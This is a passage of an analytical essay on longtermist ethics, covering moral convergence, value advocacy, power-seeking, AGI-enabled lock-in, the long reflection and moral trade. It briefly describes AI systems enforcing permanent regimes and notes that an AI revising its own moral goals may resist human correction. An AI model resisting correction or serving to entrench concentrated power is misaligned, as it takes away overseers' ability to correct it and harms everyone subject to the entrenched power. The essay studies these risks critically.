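The strength of the decision-theoretic argument depends on how closely one group's choice is linked to everyone else's. Tomasik originally thought the link was weak. If nine of Bob's friends copied him and worked on their own favourite values, survival work would lose ten times Bob's contribution, but values spreading might be 10 or 100 times as effective. He also believed the chance of extinction would hardly change if every effective altruist (someone who tries to do the most good with limited time and money) stopped trying to prevent it. Most other people have never heard of the argument and would keep caring about survival for ordinary reasons.

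In a note at the top of the essay on Reducing Suffering, he says he now disagrees with it insofar as it encourages people to defect in dilemmas like this, and that he finds Christiano's case for compromise more persuasive than he first did. He still thinks people should welcome arguments and thought experiments that help them discover what they really care about.

Baumann makes a similar distinction. Some advocacy gives people arguments and helps them reach the position they would hold on reflection, which should be good for every value system. Only advocacy that merely promotes one side is uncooperative. But he thinks even pure promotion benefits the groups overall unless their values are exact opposites, which they almost never are, since nobody wants to minimise total welfare, for example.

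That last claim is too strong when two groups want the same resources. Suppose Anna and Ben each value a galaxy run according to their own values at 1, and a galaxy run according to the other's at 0.1. If Anna persuades Ben's supporters to run their galaxy according to her values, she gains 0.9 and he loses 0.9. The overlap in their values only slightly reduces what each stands to gain or lose. If Anna instead persuaded people who would have used the galaxy selfishly, in a way that she and Ben both value at 0, she would gain 1 and Ben would gain 0.1. Baumann makes a similar point about turning egoists into altruists, which he thinks harms almost nobody.

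So advocates can avoid much of the conflict by choosing whom they try to persuade. Those who speak for beings that cannot speak for themselves also have a reply to Christiano. Chickens have an interest in not being tortured, but they can't spread values or bargain. An agreement not to campaign for them would benefit the humans who made it without improving the chickens' situation.

### How much a minority can achieve

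In Tomasik's model, supporters get a share of the future in proportion to their numbers. Baumann thinks a small minority may achieve much more than its share. Most people care little about farmed animals, but society still requires slaughterhouses to stun them before slaughter and has passed basic welfare laws. Baumann believes these measures prevent a large fraction of the suffering. If people begin with the cheapest improvements, the first supporters achieve the most. New technology could also help by satisfying several groups at once, as cultured meat might satisfy both meat-eaters and vegetarians.

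If each new supporter achieved ten times their proportional share, the same campaign would raise L by 0.001 instead of 0.0001, and the break-even odds would rise from 7.4% to 44%. But further supporters would add less once a minority had secured the easy improvements. A future without convergence would also be worth more, which would make survival work more valuable.

The slaughterhouse example is about preventing harm with little sacrifice from anyone else. People may agree to stun animals before killing them but not to give up galaxies for utilitronium, so Baumann's point helps Bob much less than it helps someone who wants to reduce suffering. Baumann also warns that a little concern achieves much only if it is consistent. Many people are kind to dogs and cats but do nothing for farm animals, and a minority that overlooked digital minds could miss most future suffering.

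One objection to advocacy is that many religious, political and philosophical groups are already doing it. Baumann replies that these groups compete only when they appeal to the same people. In his view, a bigger obstacle is that few people are strongly altruistic or much interested in philosophy. But a few people can have a large influence. He traces many of the differences in values between communities to a handful of individuals, and cites the philosopher Peter Singer's influence on animal liberation. He suggests trying to influence the values of the people who shape new technology.

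### Plan A and Plan B

People could also acquire the resources themselves, without persuading anyone. *Should we expect moral convergence?* calls this long-term investment plan Plan B. Plan A, the default for effective altruists, is to spend most of their resources on reducing extinction risk over the next hundred years and accept having little influence over how civilisation goes in the long run. Plan B might be better even if it missed 99% of the opportunities to reduce existential risk.

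To see what this requires in the illustrative model, suppose Plan A would raise S from 0.8 to 0.9, and Plan B would achieve only 1% of that increase, raising S to 0.801. Let p be the probability that the Plan B investors gain control and choose correctly in a surviving civilisation that would not otherwise converge. Plan A is then worth 0.9 × c, and Plan B is worth 0.801 × [c + (1 − c) × p].

| Odds of convergence (c) | Plan B is better if p is above |
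|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.12% |
| One in a billion | about one in 8 billion |

If the chance of convergence really is one in a billion, Plan B is better even if it is very unlikely to succeed. But this again assumes that futures without convergence are worthless. If they are worth 0.1, Plan B needs a 1.4% chance of success even when convergence is impossible.

It is hard to say whether the investors would have that chance. If they started with one ten-thousandth of the world's wealth and their fund grew 2% a year faster than the world economy, they would need about 350 years to own a tenth of the world's wealth. If a new generation of trustees took over every 25 years, and each had a 95% chance of keeping to the original aims, those aims would have about a 49% chance of surviving all fourteen generations. Governments would also have to leave the fund alone while it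 became one of the most powerful institutions in the world.

If values or institutions become permanently locked in this century, as MacAskill and Assadi think may happen, the investors will still own very little by then. Plan B therefore works only if lock-in comes late, whereas an advocate whose influence fades should hope that any lock-in comes early.

The investors would also have to know which direction is right. They could spend some of those 350 years studying moral philosophy. But Plan B is attractive only because its supporters expect most people never to find the correct view, so they would have to explain why they expect their own trustees to find it.

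### From spreading values to seeking power

Plan B ends with a small group in charge of the future, and there are quicker ways to attempt that. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) considers a milder strategy, "empowering responsible actors", for the period when AI starts to accelerate its own development. Decision-makers in that period could affect many issues at once, from the rights of digital minds to the ownership of space. Workers can choose which AI companies to join, investors can choose which to fund, and voters and journalists can influence who governs them.

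The essay even contains an argument for giving all the decisions to one person. It uses Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, in which the value of the future is the product of five random factors. The expected value is 1/32 if the factors are independent, but 1/6, more than five times as high, if a single decision-maker does equally well or badly on all of them. Each factor averages 0.5 in both cases. In the model, the single decision-maker could do about 28% worse on every factor and still match the others. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing, but he wants it investigated much more thoroughly before anyone acts on it, because centralised power has a terrible record. The model also leaves out much of the harm behind that record, because no factor can fall below zero, so even the worst ruler does no more damage than extinction.

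MacAskill has several objections to seeking power for one's own values, and thinks they are especially serious for people who decide that they themselves are the most responsible actor. One practical objection is that people distrust those who seek power, with good reason, because someone who wants power for noble ends behaves just like someone who wants it for selfish ones. Anyone trying to gain a larger share should therefore expect resistance, whereas people trying to increase what there is to share can build coalitions. He also accepts Christiano's point that we should often act as if we did not know whose values we would end up with.

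He then asks whether people who gained power would use it as they now intend. They might give in to temptation, surround themselves with people who never disagree with them, or come to want different things. They might also be wrong about their own motives. From an evolutionary point of view, a good way to gain power is to believe sincerely that you would use it to improve the world, and then to look after yourself once you have it. If human minds work that way, feeling sincere is poor evidence that you would be a good ruler.

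In the model, the chance that someone stops acting on their values once in power lowers the value of seeking influence, as does the chance that those values are mistaken. Someone with a 50% chance of having the right values, and a 50% chance of still acting on them once in power, has only a 25% chance of using that power well. In the other 75% of cases, they could do serious harm that other people might not be able to correct.

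MacAskill also argues that more is at stake in scenarios where people have a good chance of converging, and in those scenarios nobody's particular values need to win. This matters to people who are unsure about convergence, but not to those who are certain it won't happen. Even they have to consider his point that there is no reason to expect people with correct moral views to be better at winning a contest of force. If everyone with strong convictions tries to take control, the most ruthless or best organised group will probably succeed.

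He doesn't think these objections settle the matter. Abolitionists, suffragists and civil rights campaigners spent decades building influence, and they could not have changed society without it. Well-meaning people can also be too trusting. A commenter on *Considerations for growing the pie* claims that the biggest winners tell everyone to grow the pie while they arrange to take it. People join a project for the public benefit, and its leader no longer needs them once it succeeds. The commenter suggests making such seizures harder in advance, for example with free software licences, which stop a project's leader from shutting out the developers and keeping the work. The post itself acknowledges that people should use some of their resources to protect their own share.

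Forethought concludes that, other things being equal, altruists should prefer to empower other people, to design institutions that distribute power, and to gain influence in ways that are more likely to succeed if they are right, such as public argument. Someone who thinks convergence has almost no chance cannot expect much from public argument, because if better moral arguments reliably won, convergence would be more likely. She has more reason to support institutions that distribute power, because if people with mistaken values are likely to outnumber her, she benefits from any rule that prevents the winner from taking everything.

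## If convergence depends on conditions: protect and promote reflection

Whether a surviving civilisation finds the correct moral view may depend on what happens to it first. A dictator might fix its values before anyone has thought hard about them, or people might have centuries of peace in which to debate them. If convergence depends on such conditions, people can change its odds (c), and raising them may be the best work to do.

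In the illustrative model, raising c by 0.001 adds 0.0008 in value, whatever c is. When c is below 0.8, this is more than the value of raising the chance of survival (S) by the same amount. But there is no evidence that equal increases cost the same. If the money needed to raise S by 0.001 would raise c by only 0.0001, survival work is better whenever c is above 0.08.

The probability c is the product of g, the probability that good conditions for reflection arise and last, and q, the probability that a civilisation converges if they do. Raising g by 0.001 is worth 0.0008 × q, and raising S by 0.001 is worth 0.001 × g × q. Both values are proportional to q, so protecting the conditions is worth more than an equal increase in the probability of survival whenever g is below 0.8, however unlikely people are to converge under good conditions. Someone who puts q at 2% should rank the two projects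 in the same order as someone who puts it at 50%, though she will think both are worth 1/25 as much.

This no longer holds if a future without convergence (L) has some value. With L at 0.1, g at 0.4 and q at 2%, an extra 0.001 of survival is worth about 0.0001, and an extra 0.001 of good conditions only about 0.00001. So someone who doubts that people would converge even under good conditions can justify protecting those conditions only if they also think other futures are nearly worthless.

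### What could stop a civilisation from converging

Moorhouse and MacAskill call things "blockers" if they could keep a civilisation from an excellent future even if its people would have agreed on one. Extinction is the obvious example, and they list three others. The first is that evolutionary pressure shapes the future, so nobody chooses it. People could then fail to put a moral view into practice even if nearly all of them held it.

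The second is false belief about non-moral matters. A civilisation with excellent values could still mistreat trillions of digital minds if it wrongly believed they felt nothing. Some false ideas may spread better than true ones, and a few might be so attractive that almost anyone who considers them adopts them. If such an idea also discouraged further questions, people might never abandon it.

The third is early lock-in, in which people make the most important decisions before they know enough, and later generations cannot reverse them. A catastrophe that leaves survivors could make this more likely. MacAskill expects a culture recovering from one to be less trusting, less cooperative and less open to new moral ideas, and fewer of its governments to be democratic.

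Suppose, with invented numbers, that civilisation has a 90% chance of escaping evolutionary pressure, a 90% chance of escaping seductive false ideas and a 50% chance of escaping early lock-in. If these are independent, g is about 0.4, and with q at 0.5 the chance of convergence is about 20%. Removing the danger of lock-in would raise it to about 41%, but removing either of the others would raise it only to about 23%. Most proposals for protecting reflection target lock-in, which makes sense if it is the largest obstacle.

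### How values could become permanent

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) argues that history could settle into a lasting state, even though almost nothing in human affairs has lasted so far. It compares history to roulette, in which the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot.

The essay takes its definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. On this definition, society can keep changing after a lock-in. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change many times, but which country dominated could still determine which futures were possible.

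The most detailed mechanism involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that humans can. A country that dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last forever could train an AGI to enforce that constitution and put it in charge of military and police robots. Backups would protect the AGI from accidents, and the country could reload the original to check that the working copies still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could make a permanent treaty in the same way, if each could verify that the other's AI systems would uphold the treaty.

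Death has also limited how long anyone can hold power, but a digital mind need not die. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who did die could still choose the values of the people who came after them. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose designers decide what they want. A dictator might then not need secret police, because none of his subjects would want to rebel.

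Designed minds could make values permanent without any dictator. Max Planck suggested that science progresses because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works like this, it would stop once every new mind was built with the morality of its day. People might also edit their own minds. A zealot could make himself incapable of doubting his religion, and ordinary people might feel pressure to prove their loyalty to a cause by making that loyalty unchangeable.

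Regimes also fall because of new inventions, natural disasters, their own mistakes and foreign enemies. A civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would face no surprises from technology, and AI forecasters could prevent many of the disasters and mistakes. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Even without a world government, each group could keep what it had if defence were much easier than attack. MacAskill and Assadi think this is plausible between star systems, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted.

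None of these technologies has to exist when the process starts. Leaders who can hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if their risk of losing power falls at each stage. If the risk is 20% in the first period and halves in each later one, they have about a 65% chance of never losing power. If it stays at 20%, they have only an 11% chance of lasting ten periods, and they will eventually lose power.

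MacAskill thinks the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes differ in value, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He doesn't derive this figure from a calculation.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that people who worry about lock-in pay too little attention to institutions. They point out that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which has never existed. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights exist to prevent one from forming. Groups that want to bargain can already use contracts and legislation, which bind them for a limited time, and it isn't clear why they would prefer a permanent agreement.

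This is a good reason to doubt that a free society would vote for its own lock-in. It is less reassuring if one country gains a sudden and decisive lead in AI, because constitutional limits do little to protect foreigners. It also does not address the worry about space, where each group could make its own values permanent without dominating anyone else.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that people can avoid moral truths for long. A visionary who retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs may die there, and an evangelist who preaches to everyone risks being persuaded himself. So closed-minded groups should lose ground to open-minded ones, provided open exchange favours truth over ideas that merely spread well. But the second blocker calls that condition into question, and a group without rivals can refuse to listen without losing ground.

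### The long reflection and viatopia

Toby Ord and MacAskill proposed the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a flourishing society would be. MacAskill has written that it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. In the model, the period of safety raises g, and the quality of the debate raises q.

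Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), also by MacAskill, treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. People often know what a good intermediate position looks like without knowing where they are going. A teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that a good education will help. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it, and with "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. Given the record of past utopias, he thinks we should expect our descendants to find ours abhorrent. And solving problems one at a time gives no guidance when many huge ones arrive together, as he expects during the transition to superintelligence.

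His provisional list of what a viatopia needs begins with things that would help a society whatever its aims, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions for choosing well: a wide range of futures still open, people able and willing to reflect on their values, debate in which better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

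The list doesn't yet include a way to choose between conditions when they conflict. For example, rapid AI development might bring abundance sooner but leave fewer futures open. MacAskill presents this as a choice we can't settle using protopianism, but we can't settle it using viatopianism either until somebody works out how much each condition matters.

MacAskill also defines a viatopia numerically, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome (quoted in Goldstein and Salib). In the illustrative model, with S at 0.8 and L at 0, c must be at least 62.5% to meet this definition. If a surviving future is worth between 5% and 10% of the best, as MacAskill estimates, survival work alone could never reach that threshold.

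Goldstein and Salib object to setting any threshold. In their example, a small group with good morals could seize power, with a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the maximum. Keeping markets and democracy would produce one worth 45% with certainty. If failure is worth nothing, the coup's expected value is only 10%, but it offers the only chance of a viatopia. Maximising the probability of viatopia would therefore make the same mistake as maxipok, ignoring how much value lies on each side of the threshold. MacAskill doesn't propose that rule, and the problem disappears if planners use viatopia to describe what to aim for and compare their options by expected value.

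### Delaying irreversible decisions

MacAskill and Assadi suggest replacing maxipok with the principle "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". Several proposals would avoid negative lock-in by buying time. MacAskill warns that many of the ideas below may turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

One way to protect reflection is to give major laws and treaties a reauthorisation clause, so that they lapse unless renewed. Forethought cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect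 four years after that. Other countries were more willing to join the United States because the first terms were temporary. MacAskill thinks such clauses make most sense where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AI systems.

An expiry date can't undo what people did while the law was in force. If a treaty lets a company claim an asteroid belt for 20 years, the company may be powerful enough by the end to dictate the terms of renewal. Since AI could bring a great deal of change within a few years, MacAskill suggests that a law might instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

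A temporary ban on claiming resources in space seems to be the most valuable kind of delay. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever first captured a good part of it could outgrow every rival without a war. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system. Governments could agree now to a ban that starts only when it is needed, for example once the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. They might accept this easily, because most of them think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within the next few decades. A new treaty could also make any claim outside the solar system conditional on international agreement.

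One objection, raised in the forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, is that a space treaty passed now might be worse than one that superintelligent AI could later help to write. This is a strong objection to a detailed settlement but a much weaker one to a temporary ban, which is meant to leave the question to people with better advice. Another objection comes from Goldstein and Salib, who would rather hand out clear property rights, even to whoever arrives first. They expect trade to move resources to the people who value them most, and they note that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither of their companies dominates world markets today.

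Trade could correct a bad initial allocation, but MacAskill expects the starting shares to strongly influence the final ones, especially if owners can live for ever and defend what they hold. The buyers who can pay most also may not have the best values. That matters to someone who thinks a future can satisfy everyone and still miss most of what is valuable, though it may not matter much to someone who measures the future by how well it satisfies preferences.

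The most ambitious way to gain time is to slow AI development itself, which would delay many decisions at once. Countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because one that slows down may lose to a rival that doesn't. MacAskill is somewhat hopeful, since leaders already in power have little reason to gamble on a new world order, and spying would reveal cheating early enough for the other side to respond. A country with a large lead could also slow down alone. But helping one country build such a lead makes it more likely that a single power will dominate, which is one of the dangers delay is supposed to avoid.

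Few governments would agree today to a pause of several decades. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests beginning with one month. Decision-makers might then see that they need another, and later a few more. Similarly, the country that leads in AI could invite every other country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for the world after AGI, and the delegates could adopt one that lasts for only a year. MacAskill describes this as a good use of lock-in escape velocity.

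If a pause must be renewed every month and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the pause will last ten months on average and has only about a 9% chance of reaching two years. It would become a long reflection only if reflection made people steadily more willing to continue. That could happen, because people who think a little about a hard question often discover how much they don't know. But what people lose by waiting also becomes clearer each month, as does the advantage to anyone who cheats.

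### Distributed power and better advice

Other proposals aim to improve the decisions that will come soon anyway. One is to distribute power, so that no person, company or country can decide the future alone. An army could buy its AI systems from several suppliers, developers could train those systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and different branches of government could oversee them. Allies of the United States could build more data centres and chip factories to gain some say over how it uses advanced AI.

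Distributed power helps reflection by preserving disagreement. People who share power have to give each other reasons, whereas a dictator never has to justify himself to anyone who thinks he is wrong. Concentrated power also makes moral bargains harder. But if each group in a divided world makes its own values permanent, the result is many small lock-ins instead of one large one. Distributing power protects reflection only if people can still argue with those in other groups and change their minds.

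Another proposal is to use AI to help people think. Forethought suggests building AI tools for forecasting, fact-checking and policy advice earlier than companies otherwise would, and getting governments to use them. An independent agency could rate AI models on whether they help users form accurate beliefs, including whether they avoid statements that are true but misleading. Donors could pay for AI systems to do philosophical research as soon as the systems can do it well, so the results arrive before the biggest decisions. MacAskill thinks people are more likely to rely too little on such advice than too much.

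He would also like advanced AI systems to be uncertain about morality and to want to do good *de dicto*, meaning to do whatever turns out to be best. He argues that this is easier than giving them the right values directly. An AI with a slightly wrong method of moral inquiry might correct itself, while one with slightly wrong values would probably try to keep them. However, he expects companies to prefer models that make predictable moral judgements and stay out of controversy. An AI that revises its own moral goals may also be less willing to let humans correct it, which conflicts with safety.

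AI might even shorten a long reflection. Goldstein and Salib imagine a system that does the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. If most people rejected its conclusions, society could either force everyone to obey, which would be illiberal, or let the AI argue its case like anyone else, in which case it might persuade hardly anybody. The second option still seems better for someone who wants convergence, since people who obey a conclusion they don't accept have not converged on it. But with that option, faster thinking saves little time if persuading people is the slow part.

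### The costs of delay

Goldstein and Salib worry that a long reflection would have to stop economic growth. At 3% a year, the world economy would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years, and growth on that scale would bring the kind of radical change that the reflection was supposed to prepare for. They also suggest that liberal societies have already been reflecting for centuries, and ask what new process anyone is proposing.

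Supporters could answer that they want to prevent only irreversible acts, such as claiming galaxies or creating minds with permanent values, and that ordinary growth could continue. Clear limits on such acts would be new. MacAskill notes, for example, that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement on how countries may use space. But the limits would be hard to enforce. Growth makes such acts cheaper every year, until individual companies can perform them, so the authorities would have to watch more and more people.

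For most people alive now, the main drawback is personal, since many would die of diseases that faster progress might have cured. These deaths count for little in the long-term calculation, as in Bostrom's argument that safety matters more than speed, but most people don't judge policies by the long term alone.

Extra risk matters more in that calculation. Suppose a 200-year reflection would double c from 0.2 to 0.4 but expose civilisation to additional danger each year. The wait is worthwhile if the additional danger is below about 0.35% a year, because civilisation would then have a better than even chance of escaping it for the whole period. If reflection raised c only to 0.22, the danger would have to stay below about 0.05% a year. A long reflection is by definition safe from calamity, so people would have to make the world that safe before one could begin.

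### Protecting reflection by locking something in

MacAskill's list for viatopia includes stability, so that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements that protect reflection. Someone would have to enforce a ban on claiming star systems against every company and government on Earth, including any that were desperate to break it. An authority that powerful would look much like the dominant institution that makes permanent lock-in possible. Governments would face a similar choice to the one in the world-government example, where safety meant accepting lasting authoritarian control.

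Suppose such an authority would double c from 0.2 to 0.4 if it behaved well, and reduce it to zero if its leaders kept power for themselves. Creating it is worthwhile only if the chance of abuse is below 50%. If it would raise c only to 0.25, the chance of abuse has to be below 20%. A believer in reflection could reasonably refuse to create it, since leaders with that much power would be well equipped to keep it.

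The technology that makes lock-in possible might also reduce this risk. If AI systems can enforce a constitution forever, they could also enforce one that ends on a fixed date, and refuse to obey the authority afterwards. Designers could also protect only a few rules, such as free speech and the right to leave, and leave everything else open. But people would have to choose these rules before the reflection meant to show which rules are good.

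### No neutral way to reflect

Any organised reflection needs rules about who takes part, how long it lasts, whether people may modify their minds during it and how they decide at the end. These rules can change the outcome even if nobody's values change. Suppose that after long reflection 40% of people favour plan A, 35% favour plan B and 25% favour plan C. Those who favour C would also accept B, but nobody else would accept a second plan. If each person votes for one plan, A wins with 40%. If people may approve as many plans as they like, B wins with 60%. Forethought notes that nearly all major institutions use voting methods that decades of research have found to be poor, and that these methods rarely change because a new one would shift the balance of power.

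One person reflecting alone has a similar problem, because she could arrive at different values depending on how she reflects. If no fact settles how she should reflect, there may be no single answer to what she would value after ideal reflection.

Carlsmith (2021) concludes in *On the limits of idealized values* that you can't always aim to approximate the self you would become in ideal conditions, and that you have to actively create yourself, often in the present. This is a problem for any plan that treats reflection purely as discovery, because people partly decide what to value when they choose how to reflect, and they can't avoid that decision by waiting.

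People may also dislike what their reflective selves conclude and refuse to follow it, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect many would. Refusing isn't always a mistake. If a process would make a loving father care no more about his children than about strangers, he could reasonably doubt that the process was an improvement. A moral realist can tell him that the result might still be true, but an antirealist can't, and has to explain why his changed self should have authority over his present one.

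These objections are strongest against completely open-ended reflection and much weaker against correcting factual errors and obvious mistakes in reasoning, since almost everyone wants to know if their plans rest on a false belief.

### What reflection is worth if people do not converge

An antirealist may expect other people to end up with values quite different from her own, however long they reflect. She has a clear reason to reflect on her own values, so that she uses her money and influence for things she will still care about later. But her share of the future is tiny, so her reflection can add very little to its total value by her own standards.

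It is harder to see why she should support other people's reflection, which could even make the future worse from her point of view. People alive today share many of her values, and long, open-ended reflection might lead them away from those values in different directions. Suppose that reflection raises c from 1% to 2%, but reduces the value of a future without convergence from 0.1 to 0.05 because people's values drift apart. The value of a surviving future then falls from about 0.11 to about 0.07. If she believed these numbers, she would do better to make present values permanent. Forethought acknowledges that leaving values open can itself seem reckless, since a fascist regime might one day take over.

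However, making present values permanent would also make present mistakes permanent, including any that she would reject after reflection. A defender of slavery in 1750 could have used her argument. She would also be unlikely to get the values she wants, since the strongest group would probably win a race to make its values permanent, as it would any other contest for power.

She may also have reasons to value other people's reflection that don't depend on their agreeing with her. She might want others to get what they would want if they were better informed, as Christiano does to some extent. Or she might not be certain of her antirealism. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a moral truth exists which half of all civilisations would find and act on under good conditions. Then raising the chance of those conditions by 0.001 raises c by 0.00005. That is worth 0.00004 in the model,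 a twentieth of the value of raising c itself by 0.001.

She may therefore do best to invest in work that corrects factual errors and keeps any one group from making its values permanent. Both would help her even if nobody came to share her values, because better-informed people are less likely to accidentally destroy things she cares about, and she keeps some influence as long as no single group takes it all.

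## If only some people converge: trade and compromise

Someone whose values most of humanity never comes to share may still get most of what she wants, provided the others want different things. Forethought compares her to a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because most of their owners would rather have his money.

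Partial convergence occurs when only a minority, weighted by power, reaches the correct moral view and acts on it. Forethought has in mind a minority of at least one in a million, or about 8,000 people today. If only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, Forethought considers partial convergence followed by trade the most likely way to reach a future in that range.

### Moral trade

Moral trade is an exchange that makes the world better by each party's own moral views. In the main example in Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015), Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farmed animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. Paul gives up little, since he already enjoys many vegetarian dishes, and several hundred dollars more go to the poor each year.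 Victoria roughly doubles the animal suffering she prevents. Ord also uses the term for exchanges in which only one side has a moral motive, such as paying a stranger to become a vegetarian.

Even direct opponents can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun-control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the two gifts cancel out, and both people would prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam. The deal can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. Rebecca would then see the two gifts together as worth a net $500 to her campaign, so she should accept if a dollar for Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar for her campaign.

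Trades like these are rare. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge offered to match donations to the two main parties against each other and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any trades, probably because of unresolved legal questions. Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is a lack of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul really has stopped eating meat, and also that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts unbreakable and negotiation very easy. That would help Victoria trust that Paul has stopped, but a contract can't show her what he would have done without it.

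### Dividing up the galaxies

The potential gains are much larger in space. In Forethought's example, most people have common-sense values and would consider a flourishing Milky Way close to the best possible future, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. The groups agree that the majority gets the Milky Way and the utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy. The utilitarians give up only one of about 20 billion galaxies, and the majority loses almost nothing it cares about.

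If the utilitarians had 1% of the power and the groups divided space in proportion to power, the utilitarians would get 1% of the galaxies. Trade would increase their share almost a hundredfold. In the illustrative model, if the utilitarians are right and nobody else creates anything utilitarians value, trade would raise the value of a future without full convergence (L) from 0.01 to nearly 1.

The example leaves out what the utilitarians would give in return. They could offer their 1% of the Milky Way, and the majority might accept, since it has little use for distant galaxies. But anyone else who wanted those galaxies could make an offer too, so the outcome for the utilitarians depends partly on how many other people have unlimited wants.

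### When trade brings large gains

Groups can gain the most from trade when they value different resources, places or times, or differ in how much risk they accept. One group may need rocky planets to live on while another can use any kind of star system. People attached to the solar system could give up distant galaxies to keep it. Impatient people could trade claims on far-future resources for resources they can use now, and cautious people could sell claims to galaxies that aliens may already occupy.

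Two groups can also gain from what Forethought calls a "hybrid good", a single thing that satisfies both. For example, hedonists and people who mainly value wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If each group controls half the resources and considers the shared society 90% as good as its own ideal, pooling their resources gets each group 90% of what it wants instead of 50%.

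Compromise can benefit even rivals who would otherwise fight for total control. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives the example of deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has a 50% chance of winning, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects, and to keep some of every species. If each side values this deal at 60, both prefer it to fighting.

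The deal works because each side first gets what matters most to it. It would not appeal to someone who valued each additional unit of resources more than the last. If they valued a happy brain by the square of its size, half of all matter would produce only a quarter of the possible value, so they would rather toss a coin for everything. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

He also observes that bargains reflect power. A side that would probably win a fight can demand most of what it wants, so trade offers little to anyone who has nothing to exchange. Farmed animals and digital minds, for example, would need people to bargain for them. Forethought is hopeful about this where helping costs little. If most people care little about digital minds, a minority who care more could pay the rest to treat those minds well.

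### When everyone wants more

People gain much less from trade when their wants are linear, meaning that twice the resources would always be twice as good to them. If two such groups have incompatible uses for the same matter, neither can give any up without a loss. Similar views may even be harder to reconcile than different ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob cannot worship both gods at once, so each would probably gain more from trading with Claudia.

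Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that these gains are limited. If two people with linear preferences each own a galaxy, even a hybrid good that both consider perfect can only double the value each gets. A hundredfold gain would require a good that is close to ideal for a hundred different value systems.

If the correct moral view is linear too, it matters how many of the people with linear wants hold it. The original essay on convergence gives a rough guess that, when the bargaining takes place, altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear wants as among people overall. So if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, about one in 100 of those with linear wants will be.

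The guess relies on cosmic-scale wants being rare today and unusually common among altruists. It implies that altruists are ten times as likely as the average person to have linear wants, so at most one person in ten can have them, even if every altruist does. That share could easily change. Forethought points out that reflection with AI advisers, or great wealth, might lead many more people to linear views. If half of all people came to have linear wants, altruists could make up at most 2 in N of them. Many altruists may also be mistaken. If only one altruist in ten held the correct view, then even under the original guess, those altruists would make up just 1 in N of the people with linear wants.

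### Goods that everyone values a little

People with linear wants can gain far more from trade if they also share a minor interest. In an example from Forethought's 2026 essay, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of civilisations a thousandth as much as a galaxy of simulations of herself. Acting alone, they all choose the simulations. But if they all agree to create civilisations, each person gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much to her, and is a thousand times better off.

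The essay calls such things "moral public goods", following Christiano. The gain depends on how many people take part. If only 500 people owned galaxies, each would get half of what she could have had alone, so they would not agree. A single ruler would have even less reason to give up her simulations. This is an argument for distributing power widely, even if nobody is very altruistic.

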